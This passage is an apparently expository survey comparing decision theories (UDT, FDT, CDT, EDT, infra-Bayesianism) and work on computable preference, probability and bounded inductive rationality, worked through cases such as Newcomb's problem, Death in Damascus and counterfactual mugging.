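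Demski defines success for UDT exactly, as selecting the policy with the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior. MacAskill objects that it makes no sense to rely on an outdated prior. Suppose an agent once thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that, by her prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski answers that a policy can specify a different sandwich for each discovery she might make. If she originally thought it 60 per cent likely that she would prefer avocado, then by her prior, always choosing avocado has a 60 per cent chance of giving her the sandwich she prefers, while choosing whichever she turns out to prefer is certain to do so. UDT therefore selects the second policy, under which she now chooses hummus.

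This answers MacAskill's example. But UDT is optimal in a one-player tree by definition, so its optimality there gives no independent reason to measure success by the prior. Demski adds that the model does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the optimal strategy is NP-hard even for trees with a single information set, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Ex-ante optimality is therefore closer to what MacAskill calls a criterion than to a procedure an agent could follow.

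Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all "fair" problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. For example, paying people for following EDT would be unfair, but paying them for taking one box would be fair.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they cannot make this definition of a fair problem precise. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their imaginary FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts the same way as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, but agents who follow CDT or EDT might win. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the game seems to meet the definition, yet it is intuitively unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy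 of himself, but they have no general way to translate a problem for one agent into the equivalent problem for another.

Schwarz asks what kind of dependence the definition refers to. If it is evidential, EDT will often do best. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot influence. Yudkowsky and Soares can get the result they want only by reading "depends" in a way that already favours FDT.

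Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse by any ordinary measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he greatly values existing. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents, who remain childless. Demski's one-player model does not obviously apply, since father and son are different people with different interests.

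### What an agent believes about her own act

Agent-foundations researchers also complain that philosophers take the agent's beliefs as given without explaining what she should believe about her own choice. For example, EDT doesn't define the value of an act that has probability zero, so Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent ignore such acts. They note Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 observation that one can then make an EDT agent do anything by giving her suitable beliefs about what she will do. If she is certain that she will take a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill, she takes the $1, because taking the $100 has no defined value.

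Schwarz rejects both steps of this argument. Even if the value of taking $100 were undefined, that wouldn't mean she should take $1, because no number is greater than an undefined one. He also denies that the value has to be undefined, citing work from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov to Alan Hájek. One approach is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, it has probability zero of hitting any exact point, but we can still say that if it hits one of two particular points, each is equally likely.

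If conditional probabilities are taken as basic, the agent can value taking the $100 bill at $100 even if she is sure she will not take it. But the usual axioms also let her value it at −$900, because they barely constrain what she believes conditional on something she is certain is false. They help even less if she is an ideal reasoner who knows her own program. It is then a contradiction for the program to give any output other than its actual one, and in standard systems every proposition has probability 1 conditional on a contradiction.

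Soares and Fallenstein's objection about cosmic rays still applies when every act has a small positive probability. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, but a ray occasionally makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is sure she would otherwise take the $1, then taking the $100 means a ray has struck her and is worth −$900, so she takes the $1. If she is sure she would otherwise take the $100, then taking the $1 is worth −$999, so she takes the $100. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, and EDT's formula favours neither.

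### Whether a deliberating agent can predict herself

Spohn shared Isaac Levi's view that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for her own options. One of their arguments concerns betting. Suppose a woman slightly prefers coffee to tea and can buy a $1 ticket that pays $10 if she drinks tea. She will buy the ticket and drink tea. Her purchase shows what she wants to do, but not how likely she had thought she was to drink tea. Levi also argued that an agent who is certain she will choose rationally, and has worked out which option is best, must consider the others impossible, which leaves no options for a theory of choice to rank.

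Spohn concluded that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts. Savage's framework satisfies this principle because it assigns probabilities only to states, while Jeffrey's violates it by assigning them to acts too. An evidential decision theorist could still accept Spohn's principle by treating the probability of each state given each act as basic.

The betting argument shows only that bets are a bad way to measure such beliefs, not that nobody has them. Most people are confident that they will not jump out of a window today, even if they stop to consider it. The principle is also hard to apply to a program that can read its own text and reason about what it will do. Demski asks for a convincing argument that a computable agent can never know its own action by logic, and Levi and Spohn do not supply one. Slepnev's agent with the chicken rule comes closest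 to a machine that follows Levi's principle, since if its axioms are true, it cannot prove what it will choose.

### Deliberation as a change in belief

Brian Skyrms took the opposite approach and modelled how an agent's beliefs about her own act change as she deliberates. This matters in a case called Death in Damascus. Death, a perfect predictor, has arranged to be wherever the agent will be tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to her. Let q be her credence that she will stay, which is also her credence that Death will be in Damascus. According to CDT,

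- staying is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000
- fleeing is worth q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is 90 per cent sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000. That is a reason to flee, but once she expects to flee, staying looks better. In Skyrms's model she doesn't act on her first calculation. Instead, she shifts some probability towards the acts that look better than average, and calculates again. One of his rules, adapted from the mathematician John Nash, is

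$$P_{new}(A) = \frac{k\,P(A) + c(A)}{k + \sum_B c(B)},$$

where c(A) is the amount by which the value of A exceeds her current average, or zero if it does not, and k measures her caution. At q = 0.9 the average is 0.9 × $100,000 + 0.1 × $899,000 = $179,900, so c is 719,100 for fleeing and zero for staying. If k is 10 million, q falls to about 0.84. Repeating the calculation brings her to q = 0.5005, where both acts are worth $499,500 and she has no further reason to change her mind.

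Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce endorsed a similar procedure in 2012, in which the agent ends up indifferent between all the acts to which she still gives a positive probability. These models largely answer the complaint that CDT has no account of self-prediction, since a programmer could implement Skyrms's rule for a small problem like this one. But the rule requires a starting credence, which sometimes determines the choice. Suppose a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in the left box if it forecasts "left" and $2,000 in the right box if it forecasts "right". An agent who starts out more than two-thirds confident that she will go left will become more confident as she deliberates, go left, and probably win only $1,000.

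Yudkowsky and Soares also think that CDT gives bad advice in Death in Damascus even after such deliberation. Suppose the agent can pay $1 to toss a random coin that Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, she has an even chance of surviving, whereas without it she will certainly die. But if she evaluates the coin at q = 0.5005, it is worth $499,499, which is $1 less than staying or fleeing, so she declines it. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT goes wrong in cases like this. Either way, the objection is to what CDT recommends, so it assumes that CDT is precise enough to make a recommendation.

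FDT has no such instability here. When the agent supposes that her decision function has a different output, she also supposes that Death predicted it, so she expects to die in either city and stays in Damascus to save the $1,000. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how she should get her probabilities either. They note that EDT's equation leaves open how to construct a consistent prior for an agent with beliefs about her own actions, and their equation for FDT also requires a prior.

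## Theorems that aim to satisfy both communities

Philosophers usually treat an agent's prior as part of the decision problem, while agent-foundations researchers want a program that could produce the prior. Several theorists have tried to satisfy both communities by combining general principles of rational choice with an agent that a computer could run.

### Computing a utility function from preferences

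In economics, Richter and Wong's *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (1996) is about consumers who can do only what a computer program can do. They published an article on computable preference and utility in 1999. They gave their reason in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*: "I can't use a preference that I can't compute".

A real number is computable if a program can approximate it to any desired precision. A consumer's preference is computable if a program, given two bundles of goods, eventually answers "yes" exactly when she strictly prefers the first. If she does not, the program may run forever. This allowance is necessary because no program can reliably detect indifference. Suppose she cares only about money, and two sums agree in their first million decimal places. A program comparing digits will eventually reach any later difference, but if the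 sums are equal, it will never finish checking.

Richter and Wong prove that every computable preference has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function yields a computable preference. The usual proofs rely on identifying bundles the consumer likes equally well. Richter and Wong instead list some bundles with no ties between them and assign them fractions between 0 and 1 in order of preference. The utility of any other bundle is the greatest lower bound of the fractions assigned to the listed bundles the consumer prefers to it.

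Some classical theorems fail in computable mathematics. Bridges and Richman (1991) published a counterexample to the computable version of Gérard Debreu's theorem on the existence of a utility function. Even with a computable utility function, a consumer may be unable to compute the best bundle she can afford, so "buy the best bundle" can be a clear criterion that no program can follow. Richter and Wong show that she can compute it if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

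Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, which PhilPeople lists as a 2025 article in *Synthese*, extends Richter and Wong's approach from consumers who face no uncertainty to agents who rank gambles with known chances. The agent's ranking must be complete and transitive. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not reverse her preference between them, and no gamble may be infinitely better or worse than another. Lopez-Wild adds a continuity condition and a computability condition. The computability condition requires that, for any gamble with finitely many outcomes and fractional probabilities, programs can list the gambles she strictly prefers to it and those she likes strictly less. A program with access to her preferences can then compute a utility function whose expected values match her ranking.

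The example of Savage's cook shows how the proof works. She is indifferent between a five-egg omelet and a gamble that yields a six-egg omelet with probability 5/6 and otherwise no omelet. The classical proof establishes that exactly one probability makes her indifferent but gives no method for finding it. A program that tested one probability at a time might try 5/6 and then wait forever for a strict preference, because she has none there. Lopez-Wild's method runs many comparisons in parallel. It finds that she prefers the omelet to the gamble at 0.8 and the gamble to the omelet at 0.9, then narrows the range to between 0.83 and 0.84. It never confirms that the answer is exactly 5/6, but by continuing to narrow the range it can approximate the answer to any desired precision.

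*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) meets a different formal standard by giving a computer-checkable proof of the classical theorem. Checking a proof that a utility function exists is a separate task from calculating the function.

Lopez-Wild's theorem includes axioms for philosophers and an algorithm for programmers, but the algorithm takes the agent's preferences as input, so it cannot help an agent who has not yet decided what she prefers. A single pair of choices may show that an agent violates the axioms, but no finite number of comparisons can confirm that she satisfies them.

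### Axioms that no program can satisfy

When an agent doesn't know the chances, a theorem like Savage's has to derive her probabilities as well as her utilities. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether a program could compute both from her choices, but solves part of the problem in *Computable Qualitative Probability*, which computes probabilities from judgements about which of two events is more likely. The method repeatedly divides the possibilities into two events that the agent considers equally likely, much as Savage used coin tosses, and then compares other events with these.

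The method assumes that the agent's probabilities are countably additive, meaning that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Savage required this only for finite lists. Bruno de Finetti also rejected the stronger requirement, because it rules out a fair lottery over the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 of winning but some number is certain to win.

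Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, proves that no program can compute probabilities like de Finetti's, which give every finite set of numbers probability 0 and the set of all numbers probability 1. Suppose a program reads the members of a set one by one and must estimate the probability that the set contains the winning number. If the set contains every number, the program must at some point output an estimate close to 1. Suppose it does so after reading the numbers from 1 to 1,000. It would have given the same output for a set containing only those numbers, even though that set has probability 0. If the program reads more numbers before giving such an estimate, it makes the same mistake on a larger finite set.

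This result has a consequence for Savage's postulates that Lopez-Wild does not draw. Suppose there is one possible state for each whole number. Under Savage's P6, the agent can divide the states into finitely many events, each as improbable as she likes, so each state must have probability 0. Savage's framework also requires her to have a probability for every set of states, so her probabilities follow the pattern of de Finetti's lottery. She can satisfy all seven postulates, but no program can compute her probabilities. A richer set of states avoids the problem. If the states are infinite sequences of coin tosses, for example, a program can compute ordinary fair-coin probabilities for events defined by finitely many tosses.

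Lopez-Wild concludes from the theorem that if an agent ought to do only what she can do, no rule of rationality can require probabilities that no program could compute. The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects to theories of limited rationality because their standards depend on whose limits one considers. Lopez-Wild answers that the limits of computation are the same for everyone. They are also very loose, since a computable task may take longer than the age of the universe.

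### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) limits the agent's time as well. It replaces axioms about preference with a standard for learning from a series of decisions. Each day the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option each day and predicts its reward. The paper calls this prediction a promise.

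The agent must meet two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. With e for the estimate and r for the reward on day t,

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\leq 0.$$

The other condition concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days. The agent may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if it repeatedly tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the hypothesis's record (the total of rewards minus promises on the test days) falls without limit.

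Suppose the agent can take 0.6 for certain or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and otherwise nothing. If nobody can predict such digits in the time available, the bet pays 0.5 on average:

| Hypothesis | Average reward in tests | Record after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain payment, promise 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bet on the digit, promise 0.49 | 0.5 | about +1 |
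| Bet on the digit, promise 0.9 | 0.5 | about −40 |

The hypothesis that promises 0.6 always delivers it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some day on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.6. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must earn at least 0.6 on average, which it can do only by taking the certain payment nearly every day. If that payment fell to 0.4, hypotheses promising 0.49, 0.499 and so on for the bet on the digit would lead the agent to take the bet.

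Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent exists by constructing one that holds an auction among its hypotheses each day. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money and loses to more reliable ones. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even a bad hypothesis can eventually afford another test. The average allowance per day approaches zero, which prevents lasting overestimation.

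The agent needs more time than the hypotheses it considers, though only slightly more. If it ran in the same amount of time, one hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice each day, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, and so would fail its own standard.

#### Choosing without counterfactuals

The theory never assigns a reward to an option the agent did not take, so it avoids the impossible suppositions that cause problems for functional decision theory (FDT). Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer in which option A yields 0.5, while option B yields 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew every mathematical fact could not choose optimally, because it would know its own choice and see that the other option was better. Their learning agent gets nothing whenever it takes B, so it settles on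 A.

In repeated Newcomb problems, the agent learns to take one box for the same reason. Oesterheld and colleagues say their agents generally agree with evidential decision theory (EDT), and complain that philosophers have never explained formally how to assign the conditional probabilities EDT needs. A causal decision theorist will answer that in every round the agent would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Their theory does not include such counterfactuals, so it gives her no reason to change her mind.

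There is a serious argument for leaving out counterfactual rewards. Many theories of machine learning use regret to evaluate an agent, where regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what its best option would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 but could have earned 1 by taking both, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always takes both boxes earns only 0.25 but has no regret, so minimising regret here means choosing the policy with the lowest reward.

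Two of these agents can also learn to cooperate almost all the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each tries to maximise only that day's reward. In the proof, whenever an agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting, its opponent defects too, so the agent receives less reward than the hypothesis promised. The result does not show that every pair of agents meeting the standard will cooperate.

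A philosopher cannot use the theory to work out what to do in a single decision. An agent could make the worse choice every day for a million years and still meet the standard, as long as it eventually improved. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, and say that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture such as Goldbach's. The theory also assumes that the agent always has another day, so it cannot represent an option that kills the agent, which would be disastrous to test repeatedly.

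### Utility without complete worlds

Daily rewards are easy to add up, but an agent may care about something that no finite amount of experience can settle. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) argues against what Demski calls reductive utility, the view that a utility function computes the world's value from a complete description of it. He keeps most of expected utility theory but prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker version, which assigns values to propositions.

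Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button and does not care when. A complete history of the world is worth 1 to her if it includes a press and 0 otherwise. No program can compute this utility function by reading the history day by day. If nobody has pressed the button so far, the program can't output 0, because someone may press it later. A program failed on de Finetti's lottery for the same reason.

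In Jeffrey's system, the agent can instead value the proposition "nobody presses the button in the first three days". Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the button is sealed and can never be pressed, and that if it is not sealed, each day brings an even chance of a first press. The probability of no press in three days is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16, and the probability that the button is unsealed and first pressed later is 1/16. The proposition's desirability is 1/16 ÷ 9/16 = 1/9. A program can easily calculate this number, although no program can compute the value of every complete history.

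Her values also fit Jeffrey's averaging formula. A press in the first three days has probability 7/16 and desirability 1, and no press in those days has probability 9/16 and desirability 1/9. Her overall expectation before the first day is therefore 7/16 × 1 + 9/16 × 1/9 = 1/2, which is the probability that someone eventually presses the button. Demski suggests that a limited agent could revise such valuations as it learns, much as a logical inductor revises its probabilities, without representing a complete world.

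Agents may not need utility functions like this. If a first press on day n were worth 2⁻ⁿ, a program could approximate the value of any history from its early days, because a first press after day 20 would be worth less than a millionth. But the agent would then care when someone first pressed the button, which she originally did not. It may still be sensible to understand agents with computable utility functions before studying more general ones.

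Bolker's theorem gives Demski's position the axiomatic support that philosophers ask for. But it treats logically equivalent propositions as identical, so an agent who satisfies its axioms exactly must recognise every logical equivalence. Replacing exact coherence with something like the logical induction criterion would remove this demand, but Demski's essay does not define an algorithm that does so or prove a representation theorem for it. Jeffrey's formula evaluates acts by conditional expectation, so a causal decision theorist will still want a different way of supposing that an act is performed.

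### Infra-Bayesian decision theory

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose environment may be too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe. The host of AXRP explains in a 2021 interview with Kosoy that the theory also covers environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it will do.

An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case. Suppose all it knows about an urn is that between 30 and 60 per cent of the balls are red. A ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red is worth $30 in the worst case, and one that pays $100 if the ball is not red is worth $40. Together the tickets guarantee $100, so no single probability of red fits both values. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a rule of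 this kind from axioms about preference, including a weaker requirement than the usual independence axiom.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* defines a problem with a predictor exactly, as a function ν and a measure of loss. Given the agent's whole policy and everything it has observed so far, ν returns the probabilities of its next observation. The best policy is the one with the lowest expected loss under ν. This definition answers the complaint that philosophers' stories don't specify what a prediction depends on.

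The agent does not know which policy the predictor expects. Its model includes every possible forecast and treats an act that contradicts the forecast as a logical contradiction. The probability of that branch then disappears, so the remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part contributes no loss. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, let winning $1,000,000 be a loss of 0 and winning $1,000 a loss of 1:

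| Agent's policy | One-boxing forecast | Two-boxing forecast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that this looks like EDT that assigns zero probability to mistaken predictions. That description is fair here, but infra-Bayesianism and EDT differ in other cases.

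Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. A blackmailer who knows whether they have, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and it will not. EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. But a policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $10,000. These are also the worst-case losses in the infra-Bayesian model, so the agent refuses. In counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss problem in which a predictor asks for $100 on heads, it pays:

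| Problem | Causal decision theory | EDT | Infra-Bayesian theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

#### Where the method fails

In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent may have no reason to prefer the best policy, which is to leave the $1,000 when it sees both boxes full. In the worst case, the predictor forecasts that the agent would take both boxes, and so leaves the second one empty. The agent then never sees both boxes full, so it cannot contradict the forecast. It expects the second box to be empty whatever it would do on seeing it full.

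The method can fail in this way when a bad policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the bad policy. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* calls a problem pseudocausal if it has a best policy that no worse policy differs from only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. It states a theorem that an agent that repeatedly faces a pseudocausal problem and cares enough about later rounds does as well in the limit as the best policy under ν.

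Adding a little noise restores the right answer in the transparent case. Suppose the predictor fills the second box 1 per cent of the time even when it expects the agent to take both. Over 500 rounds, the chance that the agent sees at least one full box is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If the agent then leaves the $1,000, it contradicts the prediction that it would take both. With enough rounds, leaving the $1,000 becomes the best policy in the infra-Bayesian model too.

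The post describes the theory as an approximation to FDT that can run as code. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the first prototype of a program that learns from rewards using the theory. The program chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and had lower worst-case regret than standard learning programs when there was no good basis for assigning probabilities. So far it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes in which nothing carries over from one round to the next.

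Unlike Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, infra-Bayesian theory can evaluate a single choice once the agent's beliefs are specified. But the function ν already includes how predictions depend on policies, the map that FDT's critics asked for. The theory also uses the standard of success that updateless decision theorists prefer, so a causal decision theorist need not accept that the policy with the lowest loss under ν is the rational one.

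Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do not determine which distributions belong in the set, and the agent's decisions can depend heavily on that choice. If the agent thought that any proportion of the balls in the urn might be red, each ticket would be worth nothing in its worst case, so the agent would have no reason to accept either one, even for free.
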